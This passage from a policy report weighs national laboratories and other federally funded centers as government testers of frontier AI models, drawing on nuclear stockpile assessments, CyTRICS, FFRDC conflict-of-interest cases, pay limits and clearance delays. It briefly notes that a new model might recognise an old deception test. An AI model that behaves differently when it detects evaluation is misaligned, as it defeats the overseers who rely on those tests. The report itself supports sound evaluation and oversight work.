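Testing models for nuclear knowledge fits the weapons laboratories' mission, since they have always studied who else might be able to build a bomb. The fit is less clear for biology, although several laboratories have biodefense programs that could reasonably include testing AI models. A testing program can also grow beyond its original purpose. Officials with a team of good evaluators may ask it to check software their own agencies want to buy, and the team could then be busy when a dangerous model needs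 testing.

The opposite concern is that the department manages its laboratories too closely to benefit from their independence. Galvin's task force made this complaint, and a commission created by Congress and led by Jared Cohon and TJ Glauthier repeated it in 2015. The commission wanted the laboratories to have more freedom over how they meet the department's goals. This freedom matters for model testing because testers often change their plans after seeing how a model behaves. If they needed the department's approval before trying a new tool, they could spend much of the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows waiting for it.

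Some of the supervision is justified. In 2000, for example, Los Alamos lost track of two computer drives containing nuclear weapons secrets, which later turned up behind a copying machine. A developer considering handing over its weights might prefer a laboratory with strict security rules and considerable freedom in choosing tests.

### The annual stockpile assessment

The best precedent for permanent evaluation is the laboratories' yearly assessment of nuclear weapons. The United States conducted its last nuclear explosive test in 1992, so officials needed another way to know whether the stockpile still worked. The assessments began in the mid-1990s, and Congress has required them by law since 2002.

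Each year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia report on the safety, reliability and performance of the weapons their laboratories are responsible for. They must also state whether a nuclear test is necessary to resolve any problem. The head of US Strategic Command, the military command in charge of nuclear forces, writes a separate assessment. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense can add comments but must send the reports unchanged to the president, who must send them on to Congress, which makes it hard for an official to soften bad news.

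The laboratories take apart sample weapons, test components, do experiments without a nuclear explosion and run simulations. They compare the margin, which is how far a part's expected performance exceeds what is required, with the uncertainty in their estimate. Suppose a part must deliver 100 units of energy and scientists expect 130, give or take 15. The margin of 30 is twice the uncertainty. If aging reduced the expected output to 110, the margin would be 10, less than the uncertainty, and the director would have reason to worry.

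AI testers could use the same reasoning. If a model scores 40 on a test and officials consider 60 dangerous, the result is reassuring only if better elicitation is unlikely to add 20 points. Testers would find that uncertainty harder to estimate than the uncertainty about a weapon part, but a report that included an estimate would be more useful than one that gave only the score.

The laboratories also check each other. By law, each director must use "red teams" that include experts from the other two laboratories to challenge the assessment. Los Alamos and Livermore, which both design warheads, also independently assess each other's weapons. Each knows enough to find the other's mistakes, and their rivalry gives them some motive to look.

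The weapons budget is a large and fairly dependable source of money for the system, and some of that money reaches laboratories that do not design weapons. Argonne would receive $20 million in 2027, up from $10 million in 2026, for "assessment science", the research behind these judgments.

### CyTRICS

The department's Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems program (CyTRICS) is smaller but closer to the present arrangements for AI, because private companies take part voluntarily. Idaho National Laboratory leads the program and works with several other laboratories to test equipment that controls the energy system, such as the devices that disconnect a power line when something goes wrong.

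The program first chooses equipment that is widespread or would cause serious harm if it failed. Manufacturers such as Schneider Electric and Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories have agreed to participate. Laboratory staff take the product apart, list its hardware and software components, and look for flaws that an attacker could use. They report any flaws privately to the manufacturer so that it can fix them before others learn about them. If someone later discovers a flaw in a common piece of software, the department can use the component lists to find which products contain it.

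Equipment manufacturers have good reason to cooperate with laboratories, because they get expert testing and a chance to fix their products. AI developers would get much the same from a laboratory that found a jailbreak, but a dangerous ability is harder to fix. Correcting a faulty switch's software doesn't make the switch any worse, whereas removing a model's knowledge of viruses may make it less useful to doctors. Developers may therefore be less willing than manufacturers to volunteer for tests whose results could delay a product.

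### What frontier models lack

Both programs have lasted partly because of conditions that are mostly missing for frontier models.

| | Stockpile assessment | CyTRICS | Frontier model testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Directors must report every year | A 2021 law requires the department to run a voluntary program for testing energy products | No federal law requires developers to submit models |
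| Funding | The NNSA's weapons budget | The cybersecurity office's yearly budget | A share of Nuclear Threat Science, and no clear source for most other subjects |
| Object of study | A few types of weapon that stay in service for decades | Equipment that utilities keep for many years | Models that developers may replace within months |

CyTRICS suggests that a legal duty need not fall on companies. Congress could require the Energy Department or CAISI to maintain a testing program but let developers decline to take part. That would keep the agency from quietly abandoning the program, but it would not guarantee access to the most dangerous models. The nuclear stockpile assessment does not have this access problem because the government owns the weapons and the laboratories designed them.

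Congress could provide steady funding, but AI models would still change quickly. A detailed study of one model may be out of date before scientists finish it, whereas they can study the same warhead for 30 years and notice small signs of aging.

Tests for different dangers go out of date at different speeds. The physics of a nuclear bomb doesn't change from one model to the next, so a good set of nuclear questions could remain useful for years. Hacking tests need more frequent updates as models and defenses improve, and tests for deception may need the most, since a new model might recognize an old test. A yearly report on particular models would usually come too late, so it would make more sense for laboratory directors to report each year on the tests, including whether they are still hard enough and whether the staff could run them on a new model within 30 days.

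## Whether they would be independent of developers and of government

National laboratories and other FFRDCs would be more independent of developers than an auditor that a developer hires, because the developer would not pay for the test. They would be much less independent of the government, which funds them, chooses their work and can usually stop them from publishing a result. A center may also have an interest in reporting alarming findings, since these can bring it more work. Investigators of two past disputes about FFRDCs found weak safeguards but no deliberately false results.

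### What developers give the national laboratories

The Energy Department already has close ties with the companies whose models its laboratories might test. In December 2025 it announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organizations for the Genesis Mission. The list in *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, the five companies that have testing agreements with CAISI.

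The memoranda themselves may commit the companies to little. OpenAI's sets up a way to share information and discuss projects, each of which would need its own agreement, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). But developers have offered the laboratories valuable things alongside them:

- Google DeepMind promised scientists at all 17 national laboratories early access to its AI models and agents for science, according to PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*.
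- Anthropic offered its Claude models and a dedicated team of engineers to build tools for the laboratories, as *US Energy Department signs AI collaboration deals with Big Tech* reports. It is unclear how much of this survived the company's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026.
- OpenAI, besides putting a model on Venado, held an event with nine laboratories at which more than 1,000 scientists tried its models on problems from their own fields and gave feedback for future versions.

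Companies also help pay for the laboratories' computers, as AMD did with Lux. These partners mostly make chips, so they have less at stake in a test of a particular model. Data centers could tie the department more closely to developers. In July 2025 the department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge and Idaho, for private AI data centers. A developer that used one might depend on the department for land and power while the department's laboratories tested its models.

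### The argument that FFRDCs take no developer money

Liu, who proposes FFRDCs as assessors in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that the centers have no stake in the result. Their agreements with sponsors restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from the developers they would assess. This gives them an advantage over the auditors that developers will hire under the White House accord, who could lose a client by being too strict.

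The argument applies better to Liu's four defense centers than to the Energy Department's laboratories, which get models, computing and engineers' time instead of money. If a laboratory found that a model gives useful advice on making a toxin, and 2,000 of its own scientists used that model every day, its director could find the situation awkward even without a threat from the developer. The pressure is probably modest, though, because the developer would not want to lose a prestigious customer and the laboratory could switch to another company's model.

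Scientists who have helped a developer improve a model may also be too generous when they test it. A laboratory can deal with this fairly easily by having other people test the model.

The department's own interests are harder to separate from the testing. It presents its Genesis partners' contributions as one of the mission's main achievements. Officials who have praised a partnership may not want to hear that the partner's model is dangerous, and those officials also fund the laboratories.

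### RAND's philanthropic money

Part of RAND's AI work depends on a donor with strong views about AI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its first gift in this area was $5.5 million for technology policy training and research. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another $10.5 million in October 2023. Open Philanthropy later gave $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center and, in May 2025, $2.5 million for several programs, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decided how to spend the four gifts, which total $24.5 million.

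The dispute began in late 2023, when Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarizes Politico's report, which linked that role to RAND's funding. Members of Congress also questioned whether NIST planned to pay RAND for AI safety research. NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process and had not decided anything, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

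Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He alleged that RAND had personal and financial ties to AI companies that would benefit from the order. He cited the donations, Matheny's seat on the trust that helps govern Anthropic, and a RAND adjunct, Tasha McCauley, who had been on OpenAI's board.

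Some of this evidence is weak. No AI company controls Open Philanthropy, which Cruz calls the companies' charitable arm, but Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic has said that Matheny left its trust in December 2023, nine months before the letter, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. McCauley left OpenAI's board after voting to remove its chief executive, which does little to suggest favoritism toward the company.

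RAND's spokesperson responded to the reports by saying that its researchers had given technical advice because policymakers asked for it, and that Matheny had no part in the order. RAND says it does not advocate specific policies, but acknowledges that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its topics. It says it seeks donations to study questions that are too big, complex or new for its clients.

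This answers only part of the criticism, because a donor who worries about AI can get more studies of AI's dangers without influencing what any of them finds. But RAND's 2024 trial, which came out a few months after the $10.5 million gift, is evidence against simple bias, since it found no measurable benefit from chatbots in planning a biological attack. If the government wanted RAND to test models, it could avoid most of the problem by using one of RAND's FFRDCs, paying the full cost and barring gifts from the project.

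### Who may publish an unwelcome result

The FFRDC rules require objectivity, but they do not give a center the right to publish. The sponsor commissions the work and usually decides what the public can see.

Funding gives the sponsor influence even if nobody mentions it, because a center that embarrasses an official may get fewer assignments the following year. Long agreements reduce this risk by making a laboratory hard to replace, but they also give its staff a reason to stay on good terms with the same few officials for decades.

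Classification can do more damage. Federal policy has long forbidden officials to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders who cannot see the information have trouble proving a violation. Classification may also prevent the center's own scientists from defending their work in public.

Political officials can order an agency to keep quiet, as the National Cyber Director did with CAISI's evaluations of advanced models. An FFRDC working for CAISI would probably have had to follow the same order. The laboratory directors who assess nuclear weapons have better protection, because the law requires officials to pass on their reports unchanged, but people who test AI models have no such protection.

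### The missile-defense sensor test

The best-documented dispute about FFRDC reviewers began with a test in June 1997. The Defense Department sent a Boeing infrared sensor into space to collect data on a mock warhead and several decoys. TRW, a subcontractor, had written software to tell the warhead from the decoys. Nira Schwartz, an engineer whom TRW had fired, was suing the company, alleging that it had misrepresented what its software could do, and the Justice Department had to decide whether to join the suit.

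Nichols Research had already reviewed the software, but a Pentagon investigator doubted the company's objectivity because it also helped the missile-defense program office supervise the contractors. The program office then asked five scientists from FFRDCs to review the software again. Two came from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, two from Lawrence Livermore and one from the Aerospace Corporation. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), the office considered the centers' legal status enough to ensure an independent review.

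The team reported that the software had weaknesses but was well designed and worked properly. The Justice Department relied partly on this review when it declined to join the suit in March 1999. However, GAO concluded that the team had neither proved nor disproved TRW's claim, because it had used data that Boeing and TRW had already processed. Officials from the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society told GAO that the reviewers were "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical of missile defense, and that they would have put both critics and supporters on the panel. A program official replied that he had wanted people who already knew the subject and could finish in a month or two, though the review took about eight months.

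Theodore Postol, an MIT professor, alleged that the review was fraudulent. MIT, which operates Lincoln Laboratory, held an inquiry and found in 2002 that the questions deserved a full investigation. But the Pentagon's missile-defense agency would not let MIT's investigators see the classified documents, and the Pentagon did not appoint its own investigator until 2006.

In *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members*, that investigator, Godfrey (2007), found no research misconduct but concluded that the team should have mentioned that the sensor had not cooled to its normal temperature, and should have given its caveats more prominence. By GAO's account, the sensor produced more than 200 times as many false alarms as Boeing's requirement allowed. The two Lincoln authors replied that they had written their classified report for about ten people, and that those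 involved in the test already knew about the problem. Godfrey accepted this as a reason not to find misconduct.

Godfrey was not a complete outsider either, because he ran the Air Force's basic research office and the Air Force sponsored Lincoln Laboratory. His adviser, Norman Augustine, disclosed that he had worked with several of the organizations involved, and said that anyone who knows such a narrow field is likely to have done so. These ties show how hard it is to find a knowledgeable reviewer with no connections, but not that the findings were wrong. The FBI had also found no evidence of a crime.

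Little changed as a result. Godfrey recommended clearing the two authors, tightening the confidentiality rules and giving criminal investigators impartial technical advice, but he did not recommend a new way of choosing reviewers. By then one important participant had died, and a court had dismissed Schwartz's lawsuit, partly because the Defense Department withheld classified documents.

An AI evaluation could easily repeat both of the team's mistakes. Even fully independent reviewers cannot confirm a developer's claims if they see only the logs the developer selected. A report that a model failed a hacking test would be misleading if it did not mention that the model's tools had crashed.

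### The F-22 study

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which operates three FFRDCs, including the NSA's, had a more ordinary conflict of interest. In 2006 it studied whether the Air Force would save money by buying F-22 fighters under a single multiyear contract. IDA's president, the retired admiral Dennis Blair, was also on the board of EDO, a company that made the F-22's missile launchers. Blair held 31,787 EDO shares and stock options, according to *The "I" Doesn't Stand for "Independent"* by the watchdog group POGO. Three senators asked the Pentagon to investigate.

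The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest* (2006) concluded that Blair had violated IDA's rules by not withdrawing from all of its F-22 work, but that this had not affected the results. Six analysts testified that he gave them no direction. He had signed the order that started the multiyear study, received progress reports and read the final version. He had also attended review meetings for an earlier F-22 cost estimate. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stepping Down Anyway*, an IDA researcher pointed out that the multiyear study had found the Air Force's estimate of the savings too high.

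IDA already had most of the usual safeguards. The Pentagon had approved its conflict rules, and Blair disclosed his board seats every year. He testified that when IDA hired him as president, he agreed to stay out of studies that concerned EDO. But when the F-22 cost study arrived, he decided on his own that EDO's interest was too small and indirect to matter. Nobody at IDA corrected him, and the investigators found IDA's oversight inadequate.

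Blair resigned from IDA in September 2006, after giving up his EDO shares and options. IDA began strengthening its ethics program, but the Inspector General made no recommendations. POGO wanted the government to apply federal conflict-of-interest laws to FFRDCs. Applying them to anyone who supervises AI evaluations seems reasonable. A federal employee who works on a matter that affects their own finances can face criminal charges, whereas Blair broke only his employer's rules.

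The investigators also found that the Pentagon had formally decided to pursue the multiyear contract on December 20, 2005, more than a month before it asked IDA for the analysis. The Air Force then relied entirely on IDA's estimate, about $225 million, to meet the legal requirement for substantial savings. Even an honest study can serve mainly to justify a decision officials have already made. An AI evaluation would have the same problem if the White House promised a developer a release date before testing began.

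### MITRE's product evaluations

MITRE's experience shows how much influence companies can have over a tester because they are free to leave. Since 2019, MITRE has tested security products by imitating known hacker groups in a simulated network. Companies volunteer for the tests, MITRE tells them in advance what kind of attacker to expect, and it publishes the results without ranking the products. No official body appears to have investigated the program, so the evidence comes from the companies, MITRE and the trade press.

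The number of security vendors taking part in MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations fell from 30 in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025). Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew in 2025. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that Microsoft wanted to concentrate on its own security program and new products. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks also cited other priorities for their engineers.

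MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) that the team may have made the test too hard. He also said that a yearly forum in which companies helped set the test's objectives had lapsed.

Others thought marketing had spoiled the exercise. An engineering director at CrowdStrike, a competitor that stayed in the test, called it "vendor theater". An analyst at the research firm Forrester warned in SecurityWeek that companies claiming 100% scores were probably using unrealistic settings or showing only their best results. In 2024, for example, Techzine reported that some products treated harmless activity as an attack so that they would not miss anything. Used that way, they would have given a real security team too many false alarms to handle.

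The average score then became a misleading measure of how much the products had improved. About two-thirds of the participants detected less than half of the attack steps in 2024, but in 2025 the average was close to 100%. Techzine attributes this change partly to the departure of the weaker participants.

MITRE responded by offering companies a larger role. Trifiletti invites them in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* to join forums and councils that will help shape the test's design, objectives and metrics. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that MITRE set up an advisory council in February 2026. Meanwhile, Palo Alto Networks and several others joined a new program run by the British company SE Labs, which plans to let analysts from Gartner and Forrester examine its evidence before it publishes the results in January 2027.

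Companies can tell a tester when its scoring is unfair, but they also have an interest in an easier test. AI developers have the same influence over CAISI, because their agreements are voluntary. MITRE publishes the names of the participants, so customers could see that Microsoft was missing, but the government has not published a similar list for its classified cyber tests.

### The evaluator's interest in more work

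Testers can be biased even if no developer or official puts pressure on them. A laboratory that finds alarming nuclear knowledge in a new model strengthens its case for a larger testing budget. If it also needs the developer's permission to test the next model, it has a reason to be lenient. These two biases may not cancel out. Testers may be most comfortable reporting that the risk is uncertain and needs further study, since this offends nobody and leads to another contract.

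A sponsor can reduce the problem by setting the budget for several years at a time and agreeing with the testers, before they see the model, on what score would count as dangerous. It could also check their judgment occasionally by giving them an unidentified older model whose abilities other teams have already measured. If they report much more or less danger than those teams did, the sponsor should find out why before trusting their next report.

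### Safeguards

Disclosure takes little effort, and the national laboratories should publish a list of the models, computing and staff time each developer gives them. But Blair's case shows that disclosure does little if nobody has to act on it. An official outside the center should review each conflict of interest before a test starts and decide who must withdraw.

Recusal works better for individuals than for whole laboratories. Scientists who build tools with Anthropic's engineers should not test Claude, and neither should their manager. A rule that excluded every laboratory with a developer partnership would leave the Energy Department with almost nobody to test models, since Google DeepMind offered its models to all 17 of the department's national laboratories.

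Two teams would catch more mistakes than one if they tested independently. Suppose each team would miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it only 4% of the time. But if half of each team's misses came from a shared cause, such as faulty data from the developer, both would miss it about 11% of the time. The teams should therefore run the model themselves, write their own tests and report to different sponsors. This would roughly double the cost of testing, so it makes most sense for models that appear to be close to a dangerous threshold.

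Members of Congress have a good record of asking questions, having requested both GAO's review of the missile-defense test and the F-22 investigation. But the answers can be slow to arrive. GAO waited about four months for some of the main documents and published its report nearly five years after the test. Congress could require AI testers to send their findings directly to the relevant committees by a fixed date, with a classified version if necessary and without editing by the sponsor.

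Publication by default would do the most to protect testers from their sponsors. A center would publish a summary of each evaluation unless an official explained in writing, within perhaps 60 days, why a particular part had to stay secret. The summary would give the main result and any disagreement between the teams. Some developers might refuse to volunteer on these terms, which would give Congress a stronger reason to make participation compulsory.

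## Whether they can hire the people and be ready in time

National laboratories and other FFRDCs can pay AI researchers much more than the civil service can, though usually less than developers do. They also already employ people with security clearances, which matters more than pay in an emergency because a new recruit may wait five to eight months for a clearance. An existing center could probably start testing within three to six months of a decision, while a new one might need about two years. Neither is fast enough for the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 unless most of the preparation is complete before a model arrives.

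### Who sets the pay

Federal pay law limits what CAISI can offer. NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) lists a top base rate of $164,301 a year at GS-15, the highest grade on the main federal pay scale. Employees in expensive cities get more, but for most of them the total cannot exceed $197,200. Senior executives can earn up to $228,000 if their agency has a certified appraisal system and $209,600 if it does not, according to the Federal Register (2026).

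A new rule makes exceptions somewhat easier. According to ModernAction's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, raised the default maximum pay for "critical" positions to the top level of the Executive Schedule. That level is about $253,000 in 2026, and OPM's director can approve higher pay in writing. CAISI could use this for a few senior researchers, but the law allows only 800 such positions across the government.

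The operator of a national laboratory sets salaries, but the Energy Department reviews its pay system and approves its yearly budget for raises. In December 2010 the department used this power to extend a two-year federal pay freeze to its contractors' employees. The operators of defense FFRDCs also set their own salaries, subject to the Pentagon's review of their costs.

The government limits how much of a contractor employee's compensation it will reimburse. The limit was $671,000 for 2025, according to the accounting firm Aprio, which notes that it does not cap salaries. An operator can pay more if it covers the difference. The White House (2024) says that the limit applies to all contractor employees, not only executives, and that the head of an agency can waive it. By law, these waivers are for scientists, engineers and other specialists whose skills the agency needs.

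| Employer | Who sets pay | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, most staff | The government | $197,200 in salary |
| CAISI, critical positions | The government | About $253,000, unless OPM approves more |
| National laboratory | The operator, with the Energy Department's oversight | $671,000 in reimbursed compensation |
| Defense FFRDC | The operator, with the Pentagon's oversight | $671,000 in reimbursed compensation, plus a cap on staff-years |
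| Developer | The company | None |

### How this compares with developers' pay

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. At the 2026 cap, those multiples come to about $394,000 and $986,000. Without a waiver, the government could reimburse an FFRDC for up to about $671,000 of an employee's pay, which is enough to match the new PhD's pay but about $315,000 short of the senior researcher's.

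FFRDCs rarely pay AI researchers close to the limit. In 2025, national laboratories, MITRE and RAND typically advertised roughly $120,000 to $250,000 for experienced AI researchers, and CAISI advertised salaries of up to just under $200,000. Anthropic and OpenAI often advertised more than $300,000 before stock. A laboratory that paid an AI researcher $600,000 would have to explain the salary to the Energy Department and to weapons physicists who had worked there for 20 years and earned far less.

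Contractors therefore avoid only part of the government's hiring problem. They are exempt from most of the legal limits on pay, but they still depend on their sponsors' budgets. They can also hire faster and negotiate salaries individually, which could matter to a candidate with several offers.

The Federation also argues that researchers would accept lower pay for the freedom to study important problems and publish the results, noting that many leading industry researchers have been seeking university jobs despite much lower salaries. This is a good argument for the National AI Laboratory it proposes, which would do a lot of open research, but a much weaker one for a team that tests unreleased models, because developers, sponsors and classification rules could prevent publication.

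A testing team would need to hire only some of its members from the most expensive part of the job market. Developers compete fiercely for people who can train frontier models and elicit their capabilities, but have much less use for nuclear weapons designers. A team of 20 might need only four leading AI researchers. Even at $671,000 each, they would cost about $2.7 million a year, a manageable part of the $20 million to $50 million that Liu estimates for the assessor program.

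The Federation notes that some top researchers hold shares in private companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them. An FFRDC has more freedom to hire them, but a researcher with valuable OpenAI shares has the same reason to be lenient when testing OpenAI's models there as in government. The center should require such researchers to sell their shares or stay out of tests that could affect the shares' value.

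### The cap on defense staff-years

Defense FFRDCs also face a limit that higher salaries cannot remove, because Congress caps the total staff-years the Pentagon can use at its centers each year. The department divides that total among the centers. In a 2018 GAO report that Gallo cites, Pentagon officials said that demand far exceeded the cap and that they had to defer some work to later years.

Liu's program would use less than one percent of the total, but if the centers are already fully booked, even 40 staff-years would displace other work, and the Pentagon would have to decide which radar study or satellite project to delay.

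The cap does not apply to work these centers do for other agencies, so CAISI could pay the Software Engineering Institute to test models without using any of the Pentagon's allowance, as long as the Pentagon approved the work. Energy Department laboratories have no equivalent cap. However, if outside work at an Office of Science laboratory would pass a 20% threshold tied to the laboratory's operating budget, the department reviews the work in depth before approving it.

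### How long clearances take

A Q clearance is roughly equivalent to a Top Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025). Recent waits for contractors' employees have been around five to eight months:

| Clearance | Period | Wait in days | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, Top Secret level | Fiscal year 2024 | 144–174 | Fastest 90% |
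| Energy Department, Top Secret level | 2025, two of the monthly figures | 153 and 187 | Fastest 90% |
| Defense industry, Top Secret | First quarter of fiscal year 2026 | 227 | Fastest 90% |
| Defense industry, Top Secret | Latest figure | 243 | Average of all cases |
| Defense industry, Secret | Latest figure | 197 | Average of all cases |

The Energy Department's figures for 2024 come from ClearanceJobs, and those for 2025 come from the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). The 227-day figure comes from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The latest two figures, from ClearanceJobs, use a new method, so the increase from 227 to 243 days may not mean that waits got longer.

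Faster investigations have made the security clearance process sound quicker than it is. The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency group in charge of clearance reform, highlights Top Secret investigations that took an average of 57 days. But an investigation only gathers evidence for a later decision. In the latest industry figures, the paperwork before a Top Secret investigation takes 20 days, the investigation 97, and the decision 126. GAO has also found that some statistics on the process are inaccurate and that nobody measures some of the time at the start.

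AI researchers may wait longer than these numbers suggest. Many have studied abroad or have close relatives in other countries, and investigators need time to check such connections. Some of their cases probably fall in the slowest tenth, which the Energy Department's figures leave out.

Waits could also grow again. The government's main investigation agency had 98,000 pending cases in January 2026 and more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. During a backlog in 2018, the Energy Department's Top Secret cases took 385 days (ClearanceJobs, 2018).

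Existing employees avoid most of this delay. The Defense Department takes about two days to accept someone it has already vetted who is moving between parts of the department. Moving to the Energy Department can take longer, because some of its nuclear work requires an additional review. Recruits can often begin unclassified work while they wait. About 80% of workers can start after a preliminary check, though this estimate is based on incomplete agency data. A new tester could spend those months writing biology questions or building a practice network, which the team would need anyway.

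### Secure rooms and computers

A new center may wait longer for a secure room than for staff with security clearances. Industry representatives at the March 2026 advisory committee meeting complained that accreditation of secure facilities was taking 12 to 18 months because of a backlog at a single accrediting organization. The Defense Department's security agency takes an average of 64 days to authorize a contractor's classified computer system. An organization that already has an approved room can therefore add a computer for AI tests much sooner than a newcomer that needs both.

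Congress has created a pilot program that lets small defense contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on another company's approved systems. A university that operated a new testing center might rent access to such systems until its own facility was ready. The systems would still need suitable AI chips, and each developer would have to accept their security.

### Citizenship

Applicants for an Energy Department or Defense Department clearance must prove that they are US citizens. In rare cases, the Defense Department can give a foreign specialist limited access to classified information, but not to Top Secret information or Restricted Data.

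These rules exclude a substantial part of the AI workforce, though the exact share is unclear. The think tank MacroPolo studied leading researchers who had papers at a major AI conference in 2022. Of those working at US institutions, about 37% had earned their first degree in the United States and 38% in China. The share without US citizenship is probably well below the 63% who earned that degree abroad, because many have since become citizens.

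Sponsors could make hiring easier by requiring clearances only for jobs that need them. A noncitizen could design deception tests or improve the elicitation software, and a cleared colleague could then run the software on the classified system. The two would need a routine for reporting problems, since the cleared tester may not be able to describe what the model was doing when the software failed.

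### Recent dismissals and layoffs

The job losses of 2025 show that contractor employees avoid some of the risks of government employment but face others. In February 2025 the NNSA dismissed more than 300 federal employees, many of them still on probation, then reversed all but about 28 of the dismissals within days. Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia were spared because they work for the laboratories' operators.

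Probation would be a particular problem for a new federal testing office because most of its staff would be recent hires, who are easy to dismiss. Even if the agency soon reversed a dismissal, a researcher with an offer from a developer might not come back.

Contractors, even those with a long relationship with the government, are more vulnerable to layoffs when it stops paying. MITRE laid off 442 people in Virginia in 2025 after the Trump administration canceled more than $28 million of its contracts. That October, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs as an FFRDC, cut about 550 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce.

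Federal staffing problems can also slow contractors down. During the government shutdown in October 2025, the NNSA furloughed about 1,400 federal employees, including people who oversee the laboratories' work. Laboratory scientists ready to test a model might have been unable to get a decision from the official who had to approve the job. A standing program should have funding that survives a shutdown and name officials who would stay at work to approve urgent tests.

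Further cuts are possible, since the administration wants to reduce funding for science laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Argonne in 2027. A testing program could keep some of their computer scientists employed, but only if its money arrived before they left.

### How long past centers took to set up

The government has usually needed more than a year to create an FFRDC. Congress authorized centers for the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and the first, the Homeland Security Institute, began in April 2004. The department announced plans for a successor on April 3, 2008, and in 2009 chose MITRE to run it. The Federation estimates that this second process took 12 to 18 months from notice to full operation.

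The Commerce Department's cybersecurity center took about 17 months to get from its first notice to the contract award, and full operation comes later than that. The Federation hopes Commerce can establish the National AI Laboratory within two years, which seems realistic if Congress provides the money promptly.

Choosing an operator is slow partly because organizations must prepare bids and officials must compare them. In 2009 the Energy Department estimated that a competition to run an existing laboratory took about 18 months and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. Federal law lets agencies award FFRDC contracts without full competition, so Commerce could probably save several months by choosing an operator directly. But it would then be less likely to learn that another organization had better testers or lower costs.

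Gallo notes that every defense appropriations act since 1993 has barred the Pentagon from establishing a new FFRDC. Unless Congress removes the ban, the Pentagon would have to use the centers it already has.

### Three routes compared

The table gives the estimated time each of three routes would take to produce a team ready for classified testing. The clearance and founding times are based on the figures above, and the others are assumptions.

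| Step | Task order to an existing center | New program at a national laboratory | New FFRDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals, funding and contract | 1–2 months | 2–6 months | 12–18 months |
| Recruiting | None | 3 months | 3 months |
| Clearances for recruits | None | 5–6 months | 8 months |
| Preparing computers and tests | 2–4 months | During the wait for clearances | During the wait for clearances |
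| Total | 3–6 months | 10–15 months | 23–29 months |

The fastest route is a task order, an instruction to do a particular job under an existing contract, because the sponsor has already chosen the operator and the center can reassign cleared staff. The work must still fit the center's purpose. Counsel Stack's *Use of federally funded research and development centers* reproduces the law that bars the Pentagon from giving a center work outside its agreed mission, unless the center does applied scientific research under laboratory conditions. The Software Engineering Institute could probably accept a hacking test quickly, but a center that mainly writes policy studies could not.

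The estimate for a national laboratory assumes that it has to hire new people. If Livermore moved ten cleared employees from another project, it could be ready nearly as soon as a defense center. This would be reasonable in an emergency, though the other project would suffer, and the physicists would need help from people who know how to elicit a model's abilities.

A new FFRDC could also be ready sooner than estimated if its operator brought its own cleared staff and an approved building. MITRE could do this more easily than a university with no classified work. But a center that had to build a secure facility after winning the contract might wait 12 to 18 months for accreditation alone, which would push the total toward three years.

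None of the three routes would be ready for a 30-day review if the government started only when a developer offered a model. The quickest would take about three times as long as the review. Developers would also keep releasing new models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was already in use in June 2026, and the company published its system card for Mythos 5.1 on September 1. If new versions continued to appear every three months, a laboratory program would miss three to five of them while it prepared, and a new FFRDC would miss about eight or nine.

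### What can be ready before an emergency

Most of the delay comes from work that does not depend on the particular model, so the government could finish it in advance.

| Step | Can it be done in advance? |
|---|---|
| Sponsor's approval and a contract with optional urgent work | Yes |
| Clearances, a secure room and suitable computers | Yes, for people whose jobs require access |
| Terms with the developer on access, confidentiality and disputes | Mostly, though a new model may need changes |
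| Test questions, practice networks and grading software | Yes, but testers must keep updating them |
| Installing the model and checking that it works properly | No |
| Elicitation, testing and the report | No |

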